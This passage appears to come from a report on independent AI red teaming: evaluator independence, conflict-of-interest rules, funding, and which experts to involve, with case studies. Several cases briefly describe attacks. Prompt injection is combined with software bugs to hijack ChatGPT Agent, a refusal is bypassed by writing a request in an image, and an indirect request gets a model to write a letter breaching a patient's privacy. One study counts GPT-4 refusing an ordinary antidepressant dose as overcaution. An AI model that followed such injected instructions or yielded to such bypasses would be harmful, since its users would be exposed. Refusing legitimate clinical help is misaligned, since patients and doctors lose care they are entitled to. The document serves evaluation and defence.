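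Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." In the pharmacy case, the engineer who chose the default weight might not be on a list of approved employees, since nobody drawing up the list would know the default was a problem. Messages between colleagues can also show what worried them before they knew an outsider would ask.

Full access to messages would also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal channels mix safety matters with personal information and business plans, and that employees who know evaluators are reading may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. A developer could partly address these problems by opening only the channels of the teams under review.

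Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more positive. He welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, and he thinks the four organisations are good choices doing valuable work. But he argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled weaker commitments it had made under an agreement with the White House, which he finds plausible, and didn't mention the pledge. To him this looks like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping the pledge.

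OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

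OpenAI is right that there was no established standard to follow, but it did have guidance from the open letter, which had set out detailed conditions two months earlier. The two sides largely agree on the facts, since Transluce also says it doesn't have employee-like access. A narrow first pilot is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong. OpenAI could have avoided much of the criticism by promising only a narrow pilot in September, or by publishing a date for the wider access it did promise.

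### Giving an internal team more distance

Unlike Transluce, an internal red team can already talk to the engineers and read the messages, but it needs protection from the people whose work it criticises. A developer can adapt some of the arrangements made for outsiders, although the evidence that they would help an internal team is mostly indirect.

The most important safeguard is a separate reporting line. If the pharmacy assistant's red team reports to the head of product, the manager who decides on the testers' promotions also wants to release in March. The team could report instead to a senior person responsible for safety. Charnock and colleagues recommend making such a person formally accountable for the response to embedded evaluators' findings. They warn that one employee may play down bad news or lack the authority to act on it, so serious problems that remain unresolved should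 go to the board. The head of an internal red team would need the same right to contact the board without asking permission. The team's budget should also come from outside the product group, or the head of product could shrink the team after an unwelcome report.

Rotation is easier inside a large company than in a small evaluation organisation, because testers can swap products without changing jobs. Someone who arrives from the team testing a billing system won't know that everyone regards the question of patients' weights as settled, and may ask about it. The newcomer also won't know where the assistant has failed before, so the developer could replace a third of the team each year and have the others pass on what they know. Rotation won't remove assumptions that the whole company shares, and everyone on the team will still have the same employer.

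Testers and engineers should probably work together on repairs, because the tester knows how the attack works and the engineer knows what a change might break. But it's risky to start before the tester has written up the problem. Suppose a tester mentions the default weight to an engineer first. The engineer explains that pharmacists always enter the weight, and they agree on a small change to the wording of the screen. Nobody writes a report, so next year's team won't know that there was a problem.

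To prevent this, the tester can record the question, the answer, the severity rating and the reasons for it before the two groups meet, in a file that engineers can comment on but not edit. The first rating may still be biased, as the experiment with auditors suggests. But if the rating drops from "high" to "low" after the meeting, anyone who reads the file can see the change and ask why.

After the repair, someone who didn't help with it should test the assistant again. The people who designed the fix will check that the assistant now asks for a missing weight, but a fresh tester might try a case the designers may not have considered, such as entering the weight in pounds.

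## What rules decide whether a team is independent enough?

A hospital reading a test report on the pharmacy assistant can't check the testers' bank accounts or friendships, so it has to rely on rules about which ties to the developer are acceptable, and on the testers to apply those rules honestly to themselves. Such rules are decades old in accounting and medicine but new in AI. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

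Developers and evaluators have proposed different tests of independence, and one organisation can pass some and fail others. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators it works with. Accenture might pass Anthropic's test, since it is far too large to depend on Anthropic. But it might fail the AI Evaluator Forum's test, because the Forum's open letter also says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies, and Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

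The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, expects less. It lists "methodological independence" as one benefit of outside assessment, along with confirming a developer's claims and adding expertise. This is close to what IEEE calls technical independence. A contracted team could have it even if the developer chose the questions and paid for the work.

### The Forum's standard

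The most detailed rules written for AI evaluators are AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The standard covers independence, access and transparency, and evaluators largely wrote it for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard.

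AEF-1 combines requirements with a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. Requirement 2.2 is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy (2.3) and clearly disclose any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (2.4). An evaluator under the developer's control therefore fails, but one with a lesser conflict can pass by disclosing it.

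One checklist question under 2.4 is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. A yes-or-no question like this is quick to answer, and readers can compare the answers across reports. But an evaluator can answer every question truthfully and still leave out a conflict that none of them covers.

A team's freedom to publish is harder to describe with a yes or no. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, begins with a summary of what Anthropic removed. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

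METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They still can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

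### Disclosing who pays

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in larger and older industries. The Forum's letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings.

Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to be consistent with AEF-1's requirement 2.3. Under the policy, Transluce refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. It may charge a developer for an evaluation, but both must then disclose this publicly. As of November 2026, Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations.

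Transluce also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 6% came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as donations with no conditions on how Transluce spent them. None came directly from the companies.

Transluce therefore still has some financial ties to the industry, even though it takes no fee from OpenAI. More than a third of its 2025 revenue came from people who worked at two of the companies it might evaluate, and many employees of such companies own shares in them. Although donors can't tell Transluce what to conclude, they can stop donating.

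The disclosure lets readers consider whether these donations would bias a test of OpenAI's models, but it is hard to say which way they would, if at all. Transluce received about five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's, and some of these donors may want tougher scrutiny of every company, including their own.

Transluce counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if they worked for a developer when they donated. Somebody who left Anthropic in June, kept their shares and donated in July would not count, and neither would an outside investor. The combined 38% may therefore understate how much came from people with a stake in AI companies.

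### What late disclosure does to trust

The timing of a disclosure can matter as much as its content, as Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in January 2025. In November 2024, it had released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

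Critics soon noticed the change, and some of the mathematicians who had written the problems said they hadn't known of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

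None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and a developer has good reason to pay for a difficult test of its own models. But people now had a new reason to doubt the o3 score, and the best evidence against that doubt was a private verbal promise. When Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch pointed out that this didn't prove the first score wrong, because the model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's test. Readers who already felt misled had less reason to accept that explanation.

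If Epoch had named its funder in November, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and other researchers could have asked about access to the answers before there was a score. A red team can avoid this problem by publishing its funding and terms before it starts testing, as Transluce did with its OpenAI pilot.

### Ties through charities and careers

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Several of the movement's major donors regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity and have paid for much of the research on AI safety.

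In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces these ties among the Forum's twelve member organisations. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely between all three. For example, one evaluation group's chief executive had advised OpenAI on policy and run a charity's AI programme. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about environmental inspectors funded through a charity by the owners of BP and Shell.

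He judges the evaluators by METR's own test. Under METR's policy, staff are meant to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict of interest, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is demanding because it covers how a conflict looks as well as what it does. But evaluators normally apply it to themselves, and the experiments with auditors and advisers showed that people are poor judges of their own bias.

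The connections don't show that any evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman says he is concerned with the structure, not anyone's intentions, and that his map of the ties isn't exhaustive. He made it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes. A former OpenAI employee knows where OpenAI's systems are likely to be weak, which is a benefit of career moves that he leaves out of his argument.

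The complaint also combines two possible biases. Friends and former colleagues at a developer might make an evaluator lenient, while a belief that AI could destroy humanity might make the same evaluator severe, or lead it to spend its time on models that escape human control and none on wrong doses for newborns. Cutting every tie to the AI companies wouldn't fix that narrow focus. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

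### Gaps in the checklist

People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's post by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), on 3 December 2026. In it, he complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while medical editors use a conflict-of-interest policy of about one page, and that it ignores the large body of research on the subject. The length comparison is a little unfair because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency, but his specific objections are stronger.

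The clearest gap comes from the word "simultaneously" in the question about employment. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the checklist answer was no. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that included GPT-4o.

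As the question is worded, none of the three had to answer yes. But Requirement 2.4 is broader, and a job offer from the company under evaluation is surely a "potential conflict of interest". The problem is mainly the checklist, which covers less than the requirement it is meant to check. METR may have recognised this, because it disclosed the job talks in its own report, which Bak-Coleman links to as evidence. The Forum could close most of the gap by adding one question about the past four years and one about current job talks.

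His second objection is that requirement 2.2 forbids control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. If a competing software company controlled the team that tested the pharmacy assistant, the team could still meet 2.2. The team would have to disclose any shares the competitor held in it, but it could still exaggerate the flaws it found. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote.

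Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1. No public evidence suggests that the investment gives Anthropic any control. The Forum's later open letter goes further than AEF-1 here, saying that no leading AI company, including a rival of the company being evaluated, should own or govern embedded evaluators. A small stake would probably still be acceptable.

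Conflicts of interest involving family and friends are harder to regulate. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then evaluates the company with money from their father's charity. He says no specific question on the checklist would reveal this. At a minimum, Transluce's policy bars people from evaluating a developer if they, their spouse or partner, or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it. That rule wouldn't cover a sister's shares, although staff also have to report other potential conflicts.

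In a small field, friendships are more common than shared financial interests. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff were held to the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. A ban that strict could leave too few qualified evaluators. A more practical rule would bar anyone with a close friend on the team under test from judging how serious that team's flaws are.

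The last conflict of interest is that evaluators hope to be invited back. Disclosing it wouldn't help much, because nearly every outside evaluator is in the same position. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from lawsuits and loss of funding, but a developer can still punish an evaluator by not renewing an agreement. Gyges similarly complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. A contract that guaranteed the next two visits would reduce the pressure, because the developer couldn't cancel them after an unwelcome report, but only a law could remove it entirely.

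### The EU's rules for AI models

The European Union has such a law, but it leaves much of the choice of testers to developers. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing. The Article doesn't specify who should do the testing, and the Act's introductory notes mention both internal and independent external testing. The pharmacy assistant probably wouldn't be covered by this rule, but the large model it runs on might be.

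The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is stricter. Signatories agree that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will evaluate a model. They can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

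The second exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but it depends on how hard the developer looks for them. A company that offered three weeks of restricted access and no pay might well get no suitable applicants.

For evaluation teams in general, the code asks for a mix of technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. It suggests several ways for a team member to qualify:

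- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience related to the risk
- having designed a published or widely used method of evaluating that risk
- three years of work in a directly relevant field

External evaluators also need relevant expertise, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. These criteria concern competence and discretion much more than financial ties. A former employee of the developer who still owned its shares could meet them all.

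The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence held by the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. If regulators decide to score evaluators on both, they should set a separate minimum for each. With a single total, a team that owned shares in the developer could still pass by scoring high on expertise.

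### How European banks mix their testers

The EU has a more precise rule for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms that the authorities select to have a red team attack their live systems at least every three years. Articles 26 and 27 set out who may carry out these attacks.

A firm may use its own staff if the authorities approve and have checked that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test. It must use external testers for every third test. The largest eurozone banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers.

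Even when a firm's own staff carry out the attack, an outside company has to supply the threat intelligence, the research on who might attack the firm and how. This helps offset the assumptions that an internal team shares with the developer. In the pharmacy case, an outside group of nurses and security researchers might write the threat model, including the newborn with no recorded weight. The developer's engineers would then use their inside knowledge to attack.

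Testers must also have a good reputation, proven expertise in red teaming and insurance against their own mistakes. They must either be accredited or follow a formal code of conduct. AI evaluators have no widely accepted accreditation, so a regulator couldn't copy this requirement unchanged.

The rotation rule would need changing too. A firm that tests every three years and hires outsiders every third time could go nine years between external tests, and an AI developer might release dozens of models in that time. A better rule would require outsiders for every third major release, or whenever a model's abilities rise sharply.

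### Separating payment from selection

Under all these rules, the developer chooses its outside testers and usually pays them or provides what they need. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. That is a little overstated, since government teams also test models, but it describes most current arrangements.

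Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes the simpler proposal that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too small and unpredictable to support the number of assessments that will be needed. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing its founding members together and contributing the first money.

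Suppose six developers each pay $5 million a year into a fund. If one withdraws after a harsh report, the fund loses a sixth of its income, whereas an evaluator that depended on that developer alone might have to close. The protection is weaker if contributions depend on company size and one company provides half the money. It is also weaker if the developers' industry body awards the grants, because the developers would still be choosing their testers, but as a group. A compulsory levy would solve the first problem, and a board without developers would solve the second.

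Refusing developers' fees also has a drawback: the money must then come from someone else, and in this field that is often wealthy donors, some of whom made their money from AI companies. Transluce's revenue is an example. A pooled fund with a compulsory levy would take money from developers openly and in fixed amounts, which may be easier to guard against than voluntary gifts from their employees.

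Having a clearinghouse assign testers raises a different problem, because evaluators are much less interchangeable than the auditors in the Gujarat trial. A random draw could send a team of network security specialists to test the pharmacy assistant's advice on children's medicines. The clearinghouse could draw only from teams with the right expertise, but if just two qualified, each would know it had an even chance of getting the developer's next product. Accreditation could reduce the number of eligible teams further, especially if it favoured people with doctorates over experienced nurses.

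Independent testing would probably also cost more than developers pay now, especially if someone rechecked the results, as in Gujarat. To repeat part of a red team's work, a second team would need access to the same version of the model, perhaps weeks after the developer had replaced it. The developer would have to keep the old version running, and a second group of outsiders would learn its secrets.

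## When does a test need security experts, subject specialists or novices?

Suppose a clearinghouse sends two independent technical experts to test the pharmacy assistant, one with ten years' experience breaking into company networks and the other with a doctorate in machine learning. The network expert would probably start with the login page, the connection to the hospital's records and any outdated software. The machine-learning expert would try to get the language model to ignore its instructions, or plant false instructions in a document it will read. Together they might cover the technical side well, but neither may know what dose is safe for a newborn.

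### Security and machine learning

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* draws on a 2025 review by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. But the AI papers reported no attacks on the ordinary software around the model. They also left out stages that security teams treat as routine, such as agreeing the terms of the test with the host, scanning the system for ways in and analysing its weak points.

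Some of this contrast comes from labelling, since people are unlikely to call a paper "AI red teaming" unless it attacks AI. Published papers are also an imperfect record of what working teams do. Still, two groups with separate conferences and tools probably have different habits.

Security experts are used to different kinds of flaw from those in AI models. They can usually trace a hole in ordinary software to one mistake, such as a wrongly set permission, and an engineer can often fix it by changing a few lines of code. AI models fail in ways that nobody predicted, and the reason may stay unclear even after the failure. Some of their weaknesses have no known fix. For example, by 2025 researchers had spent more than a decade studying altered pictures that fool image-recognition models, but had made little progress in stopping them.

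The pharmacy assistant's developer probably can't make the language model immune to false instructions, so a security expert who expects a patch for every flaw may give poor advice. But the developer can stop the assistant from changing a patient's record until a pharmacist confirms the change.

Machine-learning experts are more likely than security experts to forget about the attacker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* repeats a common criticism that jailbreak research measures how often a model gives out forbidden information, but not whether a web search would turn up the same information. Security teams build their threat model around a particular attacker and spend their limited time on the flaws that attacker would probably use.

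The paper proposes making AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity. Some researchers instead want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The paper argues in response that attackers don't care which part of a system is AI and will take the easiest way in. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined.

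This reply is convincing for flaws that an attacker exploits, but weaker for flaws that hurt people without any attacker. A threat model built around a hacker wouldn't lead a team to ask what the pharmacy assistant does when a patient's weight is missing. The paper partly concedes this point by advising security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons.

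### A flaw that needed both skills

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI has put together a group of scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

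OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from CAISI tested an AI agent. The team got early access, which helped it learn how the system fitted together, and later attacked the released product. It found two new security holes of a traditional kind, but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack on the AI itself, which tricked the agent into serving someone other than its user. The combined attack got past the protections about half the time.

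Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

A team of only security experts might have stopped after its first analysis and reported two harmless bugs. A team of only machine-learning experts might have hijacked the agent without finding the flaws that made the hijacking so dangerous. Nobody ran the test with such teams, so this is a guess. OpenAI also chose which of its outside tests to write about. But the case shows that the severity of a flaw can depend on another flaw in a different field, which is hard to see for anyone who knows only one of the fields.

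OpenAI's post also describes a team at the UK AI Security Institute that combined experts in AI red teaming and biosecurity. The team looked for ways around the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping people misuse biology. The biosecurity experts could tell which answers were worrying, and the red teamers knew how safeguards tend to fail. Between May and August 2025, the team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, in how OpenAI enforced its rules and in how it trained its filters.

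### Microsoft's experience

Microsoft's internal red team tests both ordinary software and AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024.

Testers rarely need advanced mathematics. Some attacks use a model's internal workings to calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to produce a harmful answer. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model. Microsoft's team found that simple methods often worked just as well or better. For example, one model usually refused to help with something illegal when testers typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the same request across an image.

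AI products still have the security flaws of ordinary software. In one application that processed videos, the team found an outdated component that would let an attacker use a specially made file to reach parts of the system that should have been closed off. A team that tested only the AI model would have missed this. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the harm first, then working back to the ways it could happen. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, where a mistake could do much more damage. Red teams therefore need to know where people will use a product, which a technical expert may have to ask about.

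Testers also need to imagine users who mean no harm. Most safety research assumes that someone is attacking the model, but Microsoft's team thinks it is probably worse for an ordinary user to get harmful content by accident than for an attacker to get it deliberately. Its testers have played users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or talked about hurting themselves. The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines on which answers to count as risky.

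The team could use AI models to judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contained hate speech. For medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons, it found the models less reliable and turned to subject specialists. Models have improved a great deal since the paper came out in January 2025, so they can probably now judge some matters that needed a specialist then. The paper also offers case studies and advice from a developer's own staff, but it does not report how many flaws each method or kind of expert found.

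### Doctors at the table

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop, organised by researchers at Stanford University, where 80 people tried to get bad medical answers out of ChatGPT. They included doctors, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. Every table had at least one clinical expert and one computing expert. The organisers asked for prompts that a doctor might write, and ruled out artificial ones such as telling the model to be a racist doctor.

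The participants wrote 376 prompts. Chang and colleagues ran them on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o. The four models produced 1,504 answers. Two of six medical students reviewed each answer, and a third settled any disagreement. The students judged 20.1% of the answers inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached a patient's privacy. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of inappropriate answers, at 25.8%, and GPT-4 had the lowest, at 16.5%.

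The participants were trying to write difficult prompts, so a doctor who used ChatGPT for routine work would probably have seen fewer bad answers. For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but a newer, more advanced version didn't.

Many of the mistakes were subtle. One model ruled out a certain kind of heart attack in a woman with chest pain because her heart tracing lacked the usual sign. A reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear. In other cases, a model cited real papers that didn't support its advice.

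GPT-4 also refused to suggest an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman, a response Chang and colleagues classify as inappropriate. A security tester would probably have counted the refusal as a success, but a doctor with a patient waiting would consider it a failure of the product.

The clinicians suggested realistic cases, including ethically difficult ones, while the technical staff suggested ways of wording prompts to test the model's limits. Some of the most revealing prompts seem to need both kinds of knowledge. The models answered no when a user asked whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's medical information in a public place, but they complied when the user asked for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his office. Knowing about medical privacy helps a tester think of such a letter, and knowing about language models helps them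 guess that an indirect request will work.

However, the workshop had no tables of only doctors or only engineers, so it can't show that mixed tables found more flaws. All the prompts were in English, and the reviewers didn't include any clinical ethicists. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, mentions another healthcare red team that did have bioethicists, alongside clinicians and computer scientists.

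A later study used questions written to sound like a patient's. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that Rachel Draelos and colleagues had 16 doctors assess 888 answers from four chatbots. The doctors rated 21.6% of Claude's answers as problematic and 43.2% of those from Llama, Meta's model. They considered 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe. These figures can't be compared directly with Chang's because the questions and categories were different. Stronger models have also long since replaced GPT-4o.

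### What clinicians add to mental health tests

Judging a chatbot's reply to a distressed person takes more context than checking a drug dose, because the right reply depends on what the person has said and left unsaid. For example, a request for help with a short story about suicide may come from a novelist or from someone in danger. Tests of how chatbots handle such conversations have multiplied since 2025, and they use clinicians in several ways.

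Clinicians can contribute to a test by writing its marking scheme. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test of how safely a chatbot responds to users at risk of suicide. Practising clinicians and academic experts wrote the criteria, drawing on best practice for managing suicide risk. One AI model plays the user, and another judges the conversation by answering the experts' yes-or-no questions one at a time. Short questions make the judge more consistent and make it easier to see where a chatbot went wrong.

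Clinicians can also check how well the artificial parts of a test work. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated the simulated conversations. They had mixed views on how realistic the AI users were and how well those users showed their assigned level of risk. The AI judge's ratings stayed stable when the researchers swapped one model for another, but they could still be wrong if the models make the same mistakes.

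Many of the test's creators, including Bentley and Belli, work for Spring Health, a mental health care company. The company may want to show that its field can regulate itself, and its staff also know more than most engineers about people in crisis.

Clinicians can judge the conversations themselves when there are few enough of them. Kuhlmeier, an information systems researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and colleagues studied a chatbot based on GPT-4o that guided young people through a structured treatment for depression. Artificial users played the patients, and clinical experts assessed the sessions. This avoided testing an unproven treatment on depressed young people, but the study couldn't show whether they would have got better.

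The largest independent test so far is too big for clinicians to read every conversation. In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. At five minutes per conversation, reading 50,000 would take one clinician more than two years of full-time work.

To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude when they want mental health support. It also got special access to study how the programming interfaces most testers use differ from the apps most people use.

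Transluce found that newer models respond much better than older ones when a user is obviously in crisis, but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when they should have noticed the user's distress. The newer models would have done much better on a test made up only of people saying plainly that they wanted to die.

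OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. It covers everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI argues that earlier tests concentrated on crises and neglected most of what people talk about. The experts brought extensive clinical knowledge, but OpenAI runs the project, and its own models are among those the benchmark would grade.

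### When the right tester is a novice

Virologists can tell whether an AI model's instructions for a dangerous experiment are correct. But they are poor judges of whether those instructions would help an amateur, because they can follow vague instructions, ignore mistaken ones and fill in missing steps.

In an uplift study, researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, give some of them access to an AI system, and compare their results with those of the people without access. The comparison group is essential because some people would have succeeded with just a search engine.

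*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of this kind in a biology laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

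All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, but their only laboratory training was in safety. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Staff assessed the results against fixed criteria without knowing which group a sample came from.

The researchers had planned the trial's size based on their own expectations. In a companion study, they asked subject specialists and forecasters with strong track records to predict the result.

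| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by specialists and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the tasks without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

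Other outcomes were more favourable to AI. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks before getting stuck. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It suggests that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect, but it probably didn't triple a novice's chances.

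The experts overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without AI. But the cell task, which the researchers had expected to depend on skills people normally learn from a mentor, turned out to be much easier than they had assumed. Specialists are bad at remembering what it's like not to know something, which is a good reason to watch real novices try.

The trial also suggests why AI models that beat experts on written biology tests gave so little help. Experts write precise questions for those tests, but a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

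The study's limits matter for policy. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. But the participants had little practice with AI, though those who used it more did no better at the cell task. Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025. Far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the trial can't show that today's models are safe in the hands of a novice. The researchers also warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

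Uplift studies generally take too long to inform a release decision. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and a developer preparing to release a model can't wait that long. It may have to ask specialists to judge the model's answers now and use slower trials to find out how well those judgements predict what novices can do.

Researchers also have to choose the right kind of novice. About half of the participants came from biological subjects, so they may have found the work easier than an average member of the public would. A trial with undergraduates, however large, is the wrong test for a threat model involving a trained biologist with a grudge.

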